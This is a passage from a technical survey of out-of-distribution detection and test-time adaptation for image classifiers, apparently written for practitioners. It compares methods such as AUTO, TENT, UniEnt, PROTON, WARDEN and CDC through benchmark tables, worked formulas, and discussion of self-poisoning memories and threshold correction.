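The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the stored images, a very small form of replay. The second is the uniform-prediction penalty on the flagged image. The third compares the prediction for that image with the one from a frozen copy of the original network, and is zero if both choose the same class. Suppose the original network chose "dog" and the updated one gives "cat" 40% and "dog" 30%. The penalty is then 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3, and reducing it moves probability from "cat" back to "dog". (The 0.2 is a constant, so as written it has no effect on training.)

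The lower margin flags many ordinary images at first because it comes from training images, which the network has learned almost perfectly. The same network gets more than a fifth of new CIFAR-100 images wrong and must be less than 96.4% sure of many others. Step 5 helps by averaging flagged images into the margin, which can only lower it because they always score below it. Lowering the margin also suits the training, which reduces the network's confidence in everything.

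In the main tests, half of the traffic was OOD. The CIFAR figures are averages over six OOD datasets and the ImageNet figures over four:

| Network and ID data | FPR95, energy score alone | FPR95, AUTO | ID accuracy before | ID accuracy with AUTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 82.65% | 11.85% | 77.51% | 77.90% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 69.65% | 17.55% | 75.84% | 73.71% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 28.77% | 6.47% | 94.87% | 94.98% |
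| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 57.47% | 13.47% | 76.12% | 73.38% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 57.78% | 19.54% | 78.01% | 79.45% |

Detection improved greatly in every case, but two of the five networks lost more than two points of accuracy. (The paper's text puts the WideResNet loss at 1.13 points, but its own figures give 2.13.)

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the loss to see which ones mattered, using ResNet-34 and CIFAR-100:

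| Terms in the loss | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 79.9% | 77.5% |
| Flagged images only | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| Memory and flagged images | 12.5% | 77.6% |
| All three | 11.9% | 77.9% |

Training on flagged images alone lowers accuracy by more than 11 points and still gives poor detection, presumably because the network's confidence drops on all inputs. Including one stored image per class is enough to prevent this, and the consistency penalty adds little.

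The choice of which weights to update matters about as much. Updating the whole network gave an FPR95 of 35.5% and an accuracy of only 64.6%, and updating only the final classification layer left FPR95 at 80%. Updating the last block, as AUTO does, also kept the running time tolerable. Classifying an image takes about 5 milliseconds without updates, 3.4 times as long with AUTO, and 11.2 times as long if all the weights are updated.

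### When few inputs are foreign

AUTO learns mostly from OOD inputs, so it helps much less when they are rare. When half of the traffic was OOD, its FPR95 was 19.1% on textures and 47.5% on Places365. When a tenth was OOD, the figures were 44.9% and 77.8%. Without any updates they were 78.6% and 81.5%, so at a tenth AUTO improved Places365 by only 3.7 points. WOODS, which made 100 training passes with a tenth of its inputs OOD, had an FPR95 of 17.9% on textures and 37.9% on Places365. The networks differ, but seeing each rare input only once is probably a real handicap for AUTO.

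(The AUTO paper also gives an average of 13.1% over all six datasets for traffic that is 90% ID. That can't be right if the other figures are, because textures and Places365 alone would bring the average above 20%.)

The starting margins can matter too. They made hardly any difference for ResNet-34, but for the vision transformer, FPR95 on textures was 27.7% when the lower margin started at the mean and 53.1% when it started three standard deviations below it. An owner without labelled OOD inputs would have trouble choosing between them.

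AUTO can handle a change in the kind of OOD input. Yang and colleagues ran it on LSUN scenes and then on Places365 without restarting it. Its FPR95 on Places365 was 51.8%, about the same as when Places365 came first. WOODS, trained beforehand on traffic with LSUN scenes, had an FPR95 of 75.9% on Places365.

AUTO failed to detect out-of-distribution images when the ID images changed. Yang and colleagues replaced the ordinary CIFAR-100 images in the traffic with CIFAR-100-C, which contains the same pictures with added noise, blur and other damage. AUTO's FPR95 rose to 100% and its AUROC fell to 0.03, so it scored nearly every damaged picture of a known class as more likely to be out-of-distribution than a Places365 scene. Accuracy was about 20% with or without updates.

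### Why training for confidence goes wrong

Most work on test-time adaptation has the opposite aim of restoring accuracy when familiar objects look different. The standard method, TENT, reduces the entropy of the model's predictions:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is low when one class gets most of the probability. A grainy photo of a dog that gets 60% "dog" and 40% "cat" has an entropy of 0.67, and moving to 90% and 10% reduces it to 0.33. TENT has no labels, so it raises the probability of whichever class the network already predicts. This works if most predictions are right, because changes that help the network with clear images then tend to help with ambiguous ones.

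TENT also recalculates the batch-normalisation statistics. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that later layers receive numbers in a similar range to those they were trained on. If all the images are darker than before, using the current batch's averages corrects for the change. TENT then trains only the scale and shift that the layer applies after normalising.

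Unknown classes interfere with both entropy reduction and normalisation. If the network gives a fox a 60% probability of being a dog, reducing the entropy of that prediction raises the probability, which makes the fox harder to detect as unknown. Foxes also distort the averages used for normalisation. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 in dogs and 6 in foxes, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. In a batch of dogs alone, normalisation centres the dogs on 0 with a spread of 1. If half of the batch is foxes, the overall mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the dogs end up centred on −0.89 with a spread of 0.45, a distribution that later layers were not trained to handle.

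Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, measured the effect on damaged CIFAR images, with and without damaged house numbers in the traffic. One round consists of 15 kinds of damage in turn. These are the accuracies on the known classes:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, known only | CIFAR-10-C, with unknown | CIFAR-100-C, known only | CIFAR-100-C, with unknown |
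|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 81.7% | 81.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| New averages only | 85.5% | 84.3% | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| TENT, after 1 round | 87.4% | 72.2% | 64.0% | 54.7% |
| TENT, after 50 rounds | 54.2% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 14.8% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the house numbers lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points when the method just recalculated the averages, but by 15.2 points when it also reduced entropy. Most of the harm therefore comes from reducing entropy, which trains the model to be more confident. The harm also accumulates. After 50 rounds on CIFAR-10-C with unknown classes, TENT's accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing, and even without unknown classes, TENT is much less accurate than a model that never updates.

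Lee and colleagues propose skipping doubtful inputs. Their filter compares the updated network with the original and trains on an input only if confidence in the original prediction has not fallen. The idea is that correct predictions reinforce one another because they push the weights in similar directions, while confidence in wrong ones tends to fall. With this filter, TENT was still 84.2% accurate on CIFAR-10-C after 50 rounds with images of house numbers in the traffic.

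Skipping unknown inputs protects accuracy but doesn't teach the network to recognise them. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2024) later reported that the filtered method let through 77% of house numbers on CIFAR-10-C, hardly better than the 79% let through with no update.

### Opposite objectives

Gao and colleagues' method, UniEnt, trains on both groups but in opposite directions. For each batch, it compares every image's features with the classifier's weights for each class, using a frozen copy of the original network. Images of known classes tend to be closer to one of the classes, so the similarities form two humps. UniEnt fits a bell curve to each hump, assigns every image to the likelier one, and minimises

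L = H(likely known) − λ₁ · H(likely unknown) − λ₂ · H(average prediction)

The first two terms make the network more confident about images that probably belong to known classes and less confident about images that probably don't. The third rewards varied predictions across the batch, because the network could otherwise reduce its entropy by predicting the same class for every image.

On CIFAR-10-C mixed with an equal number of house-number images, TENT had an accuracy of 79.4% and an FPR95 of 95.9% in these tests. Reducing entropy only for likely known images raised accuracy to 85.0% and lowered FPR95 to 68.9%. Also raising entropy for likely unknown images lowered FPR95 further, to 36.7%, but reduced accuracy slightly, to 84.3%.

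The tradeoff was worse for a vision transformer on corrupted ImageNet images. Adding UniEnt to TENT raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.67 but lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 58.8%, and the network still failed to reject 91% of unknown images.

UniEnt also can't work on single images, because it needs a batch to estimate the averages and the two humps. The main tests used batches of 200. With batches of 8, TENT with UniEnt scored 31.5% on a combined measure of accuracy and detection, while the model without updates scored 39.9%. An owner with little traffic would have to wait for a batch to fill before updating.

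Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-Aware Optimization*, replace the division into two groups with a sliding weight. Their method, AEO, scales entropy so that it runs from 0 to 1 and minimises

L = −H · tanh(β(H − α))

The weight, tanh(β(H − α)), is positive when the entropy H is above the threshold α and negative when it is below, so training raises high entropies and lowers low ones. The weight is almost zero close to α, so doubtful inputs have little influence. AEO was designed for inputs such as video with sound, and it also makes the predictions from picture and sound more alike for likely known inputs and less alike for likely unknown ones.

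Dong and colleagues tested AEO on videos of kitchen tasks, adapting a network trained in one kitchen to another kitchen. The unknown inputs were videos of other activities, such as swimming. Accuracy was 50.0% without updates, 49.9% with UniEnt and 50.9% with AEO, while FPR95 was 79%, 66% and 49%. AEO's benefit here was almost entirely in detection. (Their definition of FPR95 is ambiguous, so these figures may not be comparable with those from other papers.)

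Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, added a running average of each class's features, called a prototype. Their method, UAPA, first separates likely known from likely unknown images using both the similarity to known classes and the size of the current logits. It then applies UniEnt's opposite objectives, while also pulling the features of likely known images towards their class's prototype and pushing those of likely unknown images away from all of them. They compared it with UniEnt and with ROSETTA, another method that tries to improve detection without losing accuracy:

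| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C FPR95 | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 81.7% | 79.5% | 53.3% | 95.0% |
| TENT | 79.1% | 95.8% | 50.2% | 93.5% |
| UniEnt | 84.3% | 37.3% | 59.0% | 57.2% |
| ROSETTA | 84.9% | 66.0% | 59.5% | 61.6% |
| UAPA | 84.5% | 13.6% | 60.1% | 27.6% |

UAPA's lead is less clear than it looks in the table, which only shows UniEnt added to TENT. Gao and colleagues also added a version of UniEnt to Lee and colleagues' filter. That combination had a lower FPR95 than UAPA on both CIFAR-10-C (11.6%) and CIFAR-100-C (20.6%), but its accuracy was slightly lower. Gao and colleagues used batches twice as large, so the comparison isn't exact.

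House numbers are also easy to tell from animals and vehicles. When Hu and colleagues held out some of the CIFAR classes as unknown, UAPA raised accuracy from 66.8% to 74.5% but still let through 88% of the unknown images. For a vision transformer on a damaged version of Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 22.1% to 28.5%, but FPR95 stayed at about 95%. On present evidence, test-time adaptation can recover accuracy on damaged images fairly reliably, but it can't be relied on to detect unknown classes that look similar to known ones.

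Traffic also often arrives in runs of a single class, as when a camera records only dogs for an hour. Hu and colleagues simulated this with batches that each contained one class. TENT's accuracy with the transformer fell to 14.9%, compared with 22.1% without updates. UAPA reached 23.3%, slightly better than not updating.

### Going back to the original weights

To address accumulating errors, *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) proposes returning the model to its original weights at regular intervals and letting it adapt again. This requires no retraining and only a copy of the original weights, which AUTO and UniEnt keep anyway. But each reset also erases everything useful the model has learned since deployment.

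The repeated tests above suggest what resets can do. Every round contains the same kinds of damage, so a model reset to its original weights before each round would roughly repeat its first-round result. With only known classes on CIFAR-10-C, TENT would stay at about 87% instead of falling to 54%, and would keep beating the 82% of a model that never updates. With house numbers in the traffic, it would stay at about 72% instead of falling to 15%, but the owner would do better still by not using TENT. Resets stop errors from accumulating over many rounds, but they don't prevent the harm a method does within a single round.

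Resetting only part of the model may not be enough to keep its accuracy from falling. CoTTA, an earlier method, restores some randomly chosen weights to their original values as it updates the model. Gao and colleagues found that its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with unknown classes still fell from 85.8% after one round to 35.9% after ten.

For methods that handle unknown inputs better, a reset can help or hurt. Over ten rounds on CIFAR-10-C, TENT with UniEnt kept its accuracy, but its FPR95 rose from 37% to 51%, which resets would have prevented. On CIFAR-100-C, the same method's FPR95 fell from 51% to 46%. AEO's FPR95 fell further, from 67% to 51%, over ten rounds of a test on videos of people, animals and cartoon characters, while its accuracy dropped from 59.5% to 56.8%. Regular resets would have preserved that accuracy but lost the improvement in detecting unknown inputs. An owner who can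 occasionally label a small sample could reset the model when its performance on that sample falls, rather than on a fixed schedule.

A reset must also restore whatever the method stores besides the weights. AUTO's lower margin can never rise by itself, so restoring only the weights would leave a confident network with a threshold meant for a less confident one. AUTO would then flag too few images for the network to learn much.

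### Changing only a memory

Another way to avoid damaging the weights is to leave them alone. Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *PROTON*, add a memory to a frozen medical network that compares images with the names of diseases. PROTON first scores each image by its maximum softmax probability. If that is at least 70%, it stores the image's features under the predicted class, keeping the latest 100. Once every class has five entries, it averages them into prototypes and combines two scores:

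score = −α · (maximum probability) + (1 − α) · (distance to the nearest prototype)

The weight α ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. It falls when the softmax scores in the stream start to vary widely, which Das and colleagues take as a sign that the scores have become less reliable.

They tested PROTON on photographs of retinas, with healthy eyes and diabetic damage as the known classes:

| OOD images | AUROC, softmax only | AUROC, PROTON | FPR95, softmax only | FPR95, PROTON |
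|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases | 0.54 | 0.63 | 90% | 79% |
| Retinas from an ultra-wide-field camera | 0.42 | 0.66 | 95% | 69% |
| Everyday pictures | 0.76 | 0.85 | 54% | 42% |

PROTON changes only the OOD score, so it can neither reduce nor restore the classifier's accuracy. It flags pictures from an unfamiliar camera, whereas TENT and UniEnt are meant to classify them.

The memory takes up about 0.4 megabytes, and clearing it resets the method completely. PROTON needs the opposite kind of traffic from AUTO. It learns what ID images look like, so it works best when they are plentiful. Its AUROC on the ultra-wide-field pictures was 0.67 when 90% of the images in the stream were ID, and 0.51 when 10% were. It is therefore a better fit for a clinic where foreign images are rare.

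It's unclear how much the 70% rule matters. Das and colleagues report that it keeps foreign images out of the memory and raises AUROC on the ultra-wide-field pictures from 0.63 to 0.66. But in another of their tests, a 50% rule also scored 0.66, even though it admits every image, because with two classes the higher probability is always at least 50%. The two results can't both be right, and the difference matters because a memory that admits foreign images may make later foreign images look familiar.

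A memory can also improve accuracy. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) describes a method that stores up to 16 sets of features per class alongside a frozen CLIP network. For each new image, the method takes the three most likely labels. It checks how well each class's stored features can reproduce the image's features, and how much adding the image would disturb that class's relation to the other two. It then picks the label with the best overall fit. Average accuracy over 11 image collections rose from 56.6% to 64.0% with one version of CLIP. But the method always chooses a known label, so it would still label a fox as a dog, and it could add the fox's features to the memory for dogs.

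## When does learning from its own decisions make a detector worse?

If a detector stores a fox's features under "dog" in its memory, that mistake can lead to several more. The next fox will look more familiar because a similar picture is already in the memory, so the detector is more likely to accept it and store it too. If the detector also keeps a memory of foreign inputs and stores a grainy dog there by mistake, other grainy dogs will look more foreign, and it will store some of them there too.

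In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) studied a malware detector that kept training on its own labels. When they removed biases from its original evaluation, its performance fell quickly, and they described the model as poisoning itself. In the 2018 experiment with house numbers, however, feedback between confidence and penalty improved detection.

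In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) tries to predict when learning from its own decisions makes a detector worse. The theory and measurements come from one independent researcher, so they deserve more caution than results that several groups have reproduced.

### A model of impurity

Balachandran considers detectors that don't change the network's weights but keep a memory of inputs from traffic. An OOD memory stores the most foreign-looking inputs in each batch, and an ID memory stores the most familiar-looking ones. The memory's impurity, ρ, is the fraction of its entries that the detector admitted wrongly. In an OOD memory, the wrong entries are the in-distribution inputs, here the dogs.

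The share of new admissions that are wrong depends on how impure the memory already is:

q(ρ) = a + bρ

Here a is the share that would be wrong with a clean memory, and b measures how strongly old mistakes produce new ones. If the memory holds n entries after the detector adds k, the average change in impurity is

change in ρ = (k/n) · (q(ρ) − ρ)

Impurity rises while the new entries are dirtier than the memory as a whole, and falls while they are cleaner. It comes to rest where the two are equal:

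ρ = a + bρ, so ρ = a/(1 − b)

Suppose a is 0.045. If b is 0.5, impurity settles at 9%, twice what it would be without feedback. If b is 0.95, it settles at 90%. If b is 1 or more, the memory eventually fills with mistakes, however small a is. Balachandran compares b to the reproduction number of an epidemic and proves that impurity approaches this resting point as admissions accumulate. In a memory of fixed size that discards old entries at random, impurity fluctuates around the same value.

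### Ninety-six settings

Balachandran tested the model in 96 settings, each combining a network with a known and a foreign dataset. The networks came from four families: image classifiers trained on the known classes, general-purpose image networks, text networks, and networks for scanned documents. The OOD share was 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%, and the OOD inputs arrived at random or in bursts. Balachandran ran each combination five times and used the same detector without updates as the baseline.

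In bursty traffic with an OOD share of 10% or less, the OOD memory lowered AUROC by 0.163 on average, and more than 90% of its entries were in-distribution. (The paper's abstract gives 0.163 as a maximum, but the results give it as an average.) When Balachandran repeated all the tests with new random seeds, the loss was 0.114, which is the safer figure because those seeds weren't used to develop the methods. In bursty traffic with 1% OOD inputs, the memory lowered AUROC in all 96 settings, by up to 0.41.

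This failure could be hard to notice. The poisoned detector flagged almost nothing, so its false-alarm rate fell towards zero. An owner who tracked only complaints about false alarms might think the update had worked.

The ID memory did much less damage, with an average loss of 0.026. It collects inputs that look familiar, and when OOD inputs are rare, nearly all of those are in fact ID.

A memory could do little to improve detection in these tests. Adding thousands of genuine ID examples to the ID memory changed AUROC by less than 0.005, and even a clean OOD memory made detection worse. Balachandran attributes this to features that were already well scaled. Stored examples did help the medical detectors CSO and PROTON, so the losses here are evidence that a memory is risky, but they don't show whether one would help elsewhere.

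### Why quiet traffic and bursts are dangerous

Across all the tests, the best fit for the OOD memory was a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, which gives a resting impurity of 91%. That makes feedback look like the main culprit. But Balachandran also fitted each OOD share separately, and those results point to another cause. The last two columns below follow from the formula:

| OOD share | a | b | Resting impurity | Impurity without feedback |
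|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% | 94% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% | 2% |

At an OOD share of 1%, the memory would be almost as contaminated without feedback, because the detector admits a fixed fraction of every batch, whether or not the batch contains any OOD inputs.

Suppose a detector must admit the 10 most foreign-looking inputs from each batch of 100 to its memory, and 10% of the traffic is foxes and the rest dogs. If each batch contains ten foxes, a detector that ranks inputs perfectly will admit only foxes. But if the foxes all arrive in one batch out of every ten, the detector has to admit ten dogs from each of the other nine. Its memory ends up 90% dogs, even though it ranked every input correctly. If only 1% of the traffic is foxes, the memory ends up 90% dogs when the foxes arrive evenly and 99% dogs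 when they arrive in bursts that fill whole batches.

Another test by Balachandran supports this explanation. In bursty traffic with few OOD inputs, raising the quota from 5% to 50% of each batch increased the average drop in AUROC from 0.08 to 0.37.

Feedback multiplies the error by a larger factor as OOD inputs become more common. When they make up 50% of inputs, feedback multiplies the original error by ten, but that error is only 2%. The combined effect is worst at shares of 5% and 10%, where the original error is already substantial and feedback makes it much worse.

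Balachandran presents the theory as one of sharp thresholds, but the evidence for the thresholds is weaker. The overall b was between 0.929 and 0.959 in every setting, so no test reached the point where feedback alone would fill the memory with mistakes. Balachandran also reports that the model correctly predicted the critical OOD share, the lowest at which impurity reaches a half, in all 96 settings, but this test would have been hard to fail. Impurity is highest when OOD inputs are rarest, so the critical share is generally just the lowest share tested, 1%, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor of about three.

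### Admitting only on fixed evidence

Balachandran's first remedy, WARDEN, removes both the feedback and the quota. It scores each input with the original detector and compares the result with a fixed reserve of ID examples. Since the memory doesn't affect what enters it, old mistakes can't cause new ones. With no quota to fill, a batch of ordinary dogs can leave the memory unchanged.

The comparison starts with a conformal p-value:

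p = (1 + number of reserve examples that score at least as high) / (1 + size of the reserve)

A low p means few known examples look as foreign as this input. WARDEN converts p into a measure of evidence, e = 0.1 · p^(−0.9). In a batch of 64, it finds the largest k for which the k inputs with the strongest evidence each have an e of at least 640/k, and admits those k inputs. This rule keeps the expected share of wrong admissions in each batch to at most 10%.

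With Balachandran's reserve of 1,500 examples, the lowest possible p is 1/1,501, which gives an e of about 72. k must then be at least nine to satisfy the rule. However strange a fox looks, it can enter the memory only if at least eight other inputs in its batch also look extremely foreign. Admitting one fox on its own would require a reserve of about 17,000 examples. The gate works well with large bursts, but it would keep out the first few badgers.

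WARDEN kept impurity in the memory at or below 11.1% in the main tests, compared with more than 90% for the OOD memory without a gate. But the cleaner memory didn't improve detection. WARDEN uses half of its false-alarm allowance on the memory, and in these tests it typically caught 11 percentage points fewer OOD inputs than a detector with no memory that used the whole allowance on the original score.

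The gate also depends on the reserve resembling current ID traffic. Balachandran used held-out examples from the same distribution as the test inputs. If the dogs in the traffic change, the gate will let more of them through as foreign, and the owner will need a new reserve of confirmed dogs.

TINS, the CLIP detector from Yang and colleagues, has a looser check of the same kind. It discards any learned "foreign" description that resembles a known class as closely as that class's own name does. It measures resemblance against stored averages of labelled images, which traffic can't alter. The check seems to miss some bad descriptions, since TINS still did much worse when ID images far outnumbered OOD ones.

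### Correcting the threshold

A detector that never updates can't get worse by learning from its own decisions, but its threshold can still be wrong. Balachandran set such a detector's threshold to flag 10% of in-distribution inputs, and it flagged 19.4%.

Much of the cause may be overfitting, although Balachandran calls it drift. The threshold was set on training examples, and the training and test images in a benchmark such as CIFAR come from the same collection. A threshold set on held-out ID examples gave a rate of 10.0%. An owner who sets the threshold on held-out examples, as is usual, would avoid this error at the start, but a real change in the dogs could cause a similar one later.

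The second remedy, CDC, resets the threshold using recent unlabelled traffic. Suppose the owner will tolerate a false-alarm rate of α and has an estimate π̂ of the OOD share that is not too low. CDC chooses the threshold that flags a share α(1 − π̂) of all traffic. Even if every flagged input were ID, the false-alarm rate would be

α(1 − π̂)/(1 − π) ≤ α

For example, if α is 0.10 and both π and π̂ are 0.05, CDC flags 9.5% of the traffic. ID inputs make up 95% of the traffic, so even if every flagged input were ID, only a tenth of ID inputs would be false alarms. CDC can therefore limit false alarms without identifying which flagged inputs are foreign.

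To estimate π, CDC compares the traffic with old ID examples. About half of ordinary ID inputs should score below the median of those examples. If only 46% of the traffic does, the estimate is 1 − 0.46/0.5, or 8%, and CDC adds a safety margin. If the dogs have begun to score higher, the estimate will be too high, and CDC will miss some OOD inputs it could have flagged, but this won't cause false alarms. If many OOD inputs score below the median, the estimate will be too low, which is the dangerous error. To guard against it, the owner can set π̂ to the highest OOD share that seems plausible.

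Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs where the old threshold gave a false-alarm rate of at least 12%. With CDC, the rate averaged 4.2% and peaked at 7.5%, below the intended 10%. But CDC typically caught only 67% as many OOD inputs as a threshold set on labelled, current ID examples. Some of this loss occurred because CDC's threshold was stricter than necessary, with an average false-alarm rate less than half the intended 10%.

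### What unlabelled traffic can't reveal

Some of the loss is unavoidable. Balachandran proves this by describing two situations that produce exactly the same unlabelled scores.

Start with a threshold that flags 10% of dogs. In the first situation, 5% of the traffic is foxes, and their scores are distributed exactly like those of the 10% most unusual dogs. The share of traffic above the threshold is then

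0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

In the second situation, there are no foxes. The dogs have changed, and 14.5% of them now score above the threshold, with the same distribution of scores as before.

A detector that sees only scores must treat the two alike. If there are no foxes, it has to let some of the 14.5% pass to keep false alarms at 10%, so it can flag at most 0.10/0.145, or 69%, of that group. If there are foxes, they are spread through the group in the same way as the dogs, so the detector catches at most 69% of them. In general, the limit is

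α / (π + α(1 − π))

For α = 0.10, this is 92% at an OOD share of 1%, 69% at 5% and 53% at 10%.

This is an exact version of the problem with the 585 flags, which could have come from several different kinds of traffic. No amount of unlabelled traffic will solve it, because more traffic only helps estimate more precisely a distribution that fits both explanations. A different score might help if it measured something that differs between foxes and unusual dogs.

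The limit is on what a method can guarantee in the worst case. A detector can catch far more foreign inputs if they look nothing like unusual dogs. CDC's overall figure of 67% is a median over several OOD shares and datasets, so it is not directly comparable to the 69% limit. At an OOD share of 5%, CDC's median was 75%, above the limit, because the foreign inputs in the benchmarks were easier to recognise than those in the proof.

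### How far a few labels go

In Balachandran's example, a person can easily tell the two situations apart by looking at a few of the inputs above the threshold. If foxes are present, they make up 34% of those inputs, so ten chosen at random have only about a 1.5% chance of including none. At an OOD share of 1%, foxes make up 9% of the group, and labeling 50 random inputs leaves less than a 1% chance of missing them all. Real traffic may combine foxes with a change in the dogs, and measuring how much of each there is would take more labels.

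Once the owner knows the dogs haven't changed, the old threshold is right again. It catches all of these foxes while keeping the false-alarm rate at 10%.

Labels can also repair the reference examples used to set a threshold. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) studied supposedly clean ID sets that contain a few OOD inputs. Those inputs usually have high scores, so they push the threshold up. The detector then raises fewer false alarms than the owner allowed but misses more OOD inputs.

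They tested several remedies with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and six OOD datasets in turn. The target false-alarm rate was 1%. These are the averages when 3% of the reference set was OOD, with detections relative to doing nothing:

| Treatment of the reference set | False-alarm rate | Detections |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Remove the highest-scoring 3% without checking | 2.7% | 2.79 |
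| Label the 50 highest-scoring inputs and remove the OOD ones | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| Use only the ID inputs among 50 labelled at random | 0% | 0 |
| Remove every OOD input | 1.0% | 1.55 |

Cleaning with fifty labels worked nearly as well as perfect cleaning. Removing the highest-scoring inputs without labels caught more out-of-distribution inputs, but only by exceeding the limit on false alarms. It also removed unusual dogs, so the remaining dogs looked more alike and the threshold was set too low.

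The 50 random labels were useless because the lowest possible p-value with a reference set of 50 examples is 1/51, or about 2%, so a detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate never flags anything. Keeping a large, slightly contaminated reference set and using the labels on its most suspicious members works much better. At 5% contamination, the advantage over doing nothing was 1.79, compared with 1.96 for perfect cleaning, so 50 labels were no longer quite enough.

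A lasting guarantee about missed OOD inputs requires far more human checking. In a simulation by Vishwakarma and colleagues with a 5% limit on missed OOD inputs, people had to check 1,770 inputs before the system could set its first threshold when 20% of inputs were OOD, and 14,167 when 2.5% were. In both cases, about 354 of the checked inputs would be OOD. At that rate, if only 1% of inputs were OOD, people would have to check about 35,000 before the detector could make any decisions by itself.

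The guarantee also assumes that the kind of OOD input stays the same. If the estimated share of misses rises clearly above the limit, one version of the system discards its evidence and sends every input to people again. Using only recent OOD inputs reveals a change sooner but leaves less evidence to work with.

Correct labels keep wrong examples out of the training data, but the detector can still become too specialised. ASAT, the system from Yamada and colleagues, relearns its score as well as adjusting its threshold. When the OOD images changed from scenes to CIFAR-100 objects, it at first accepted more of them than a system that adjusted only its threshold. It recovered quickly, and it accepted more ID inputs than the other system both before and after the change.

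### Deliberate poisoning

Anyone who can send inputs to a system that learns from its traffic can influence what it learns. A sender might try to corrupt later updates or just get one input past the detector.

Balachandran proves that WARDEN's limit on wrong admissions holds whatever foreign inputs the sender chooses. A wrong admission is a genuine ID input that enters the OOD memory, and the gate compares it only with the reserve, so the sender controls neither the input nor what it is compared with. The proof requires the owner to have collected the reserve before deployment, from a source the sender couldn't influence.

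The gate doesn't protect against evasion. In a simulated attack that made foreign inputs steadily more like ordinary ones, the share WARDEN caught fell from 62% to 0.4%, although false alarms didn't increase and the memory stayed clean. Balachandran tried only one simple attack, which altered the network's internal features directly, so the result is weak evidence of how difficult evasion would be in practice.

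### Weights instead of memories

The impurity model doesn't cover updates to a network's weights. An entry in a memory is either right or wrong, and the owner can delete it. A wrong training example slightly changes the network's scores for many inputs, and removing it from the dataset later doesn't undo the change.

Part of the model still applies, because the share of wrong examples in the first update depends on the traffic and the selection rule, whether the examples go into a memory or a training set. If an owner fine-tunes every week on the tenth of the traffic that looks most foreign, weeks with little foreign traffic will teach the network to reject dogs. A jailbreak filter that trains on a fixed share of suspicious prompts would have the same problem.

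The strength of the feedback, b, can't be obtained from Balachandran's measurements. When a network's weights are updated, b probably depends on how much the network trains on each batch of its own labels. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), for example, describes speech models that repeatedly labelled recordings for emotion or emphasis and trained on the results. One model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 with 50 epochs between rounds of labelling, but training was stable with 10 epochs.

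Keeping old data also helps. *Context Collapse* (2026) analyses a simple regression model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs. Its weights eventually diverge if each round uses only new outputs. If the data accumulate, the weights settle, though not necessarily on the right values. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) shows a different failure in a classifier that represents two classes as bell curves and updates them from its own predictions. If it keeps mistaking the first class for the second, the second curve can absorb both classes, and the model then predicts the second class for everything.

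On real malware data, *MORPH* (2024) compared DroidEvolver++, Kan and colleagues' improved detector, with a copy that didn't update. Training on its own labels lowered the detector's F1 score by a further 2.65%. *LFreeDA* (2025) avoids repeated self-labelling, on the grounds that errors spread too quickly when malware changes a lot.

More careful self-labelling can still work. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) keeps the original labelled files in every update and adds only files that the current model labels confidently. It sets separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless software because malware tends to change faster. On one set of Android apps, this raised the F1 score of XGBoost, a decision-tree model, from 44.9% to 57.1%, compared with 68.3% when updating with correct labels. On a set of Windows files where another tree model already scored 96.3%, the same method lowered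 the score slightly, to 96.1%. As with the memories, updating had little to add where the frozen model still worked well.

The choice of which labels to obtain also matters when updating a model's weights. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses gradients to choose which traffic inputs people should label, then trains both the classifier and the detector on them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong self-labels as the main cause of collapse in language models that learn from their own answers. Its method gets correct labels where they would change the training signal most. This prevented collapse, while other ways of choosing which labels to correct did not.

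A detector can pass its mistakes to its replacement even if the replacement is trained from scratch. Alam and colleagues rebuild their tree models every month, so they keep no old weights, but last month's model still chooses and labels the new training files. If it labels a malicious file harmless with enough confidence, the new model will learn the same mistake. To remove the error, the owner has to correct or discard the label as well as replace the weights.

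## Can a model keep its accuracy and still lose its ability to detect foreign inputs?

A classifier's owner may decide to add a class that was previously foreign. If foxes keep turning up, the owner may have someone label a few hundred fox pictures and add "fox" to the classifier's outputs, then later do the same for badgers. Researchers call this class-incremental learning. Each update changes what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). After the first update, the detector should accept foxes but still flag badgers. It should also still accept dogs, even if the owner has kept few of the old dog pictures.

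Such an update can damage two abilities. ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, measure each separately for every group of classes that arrived together:

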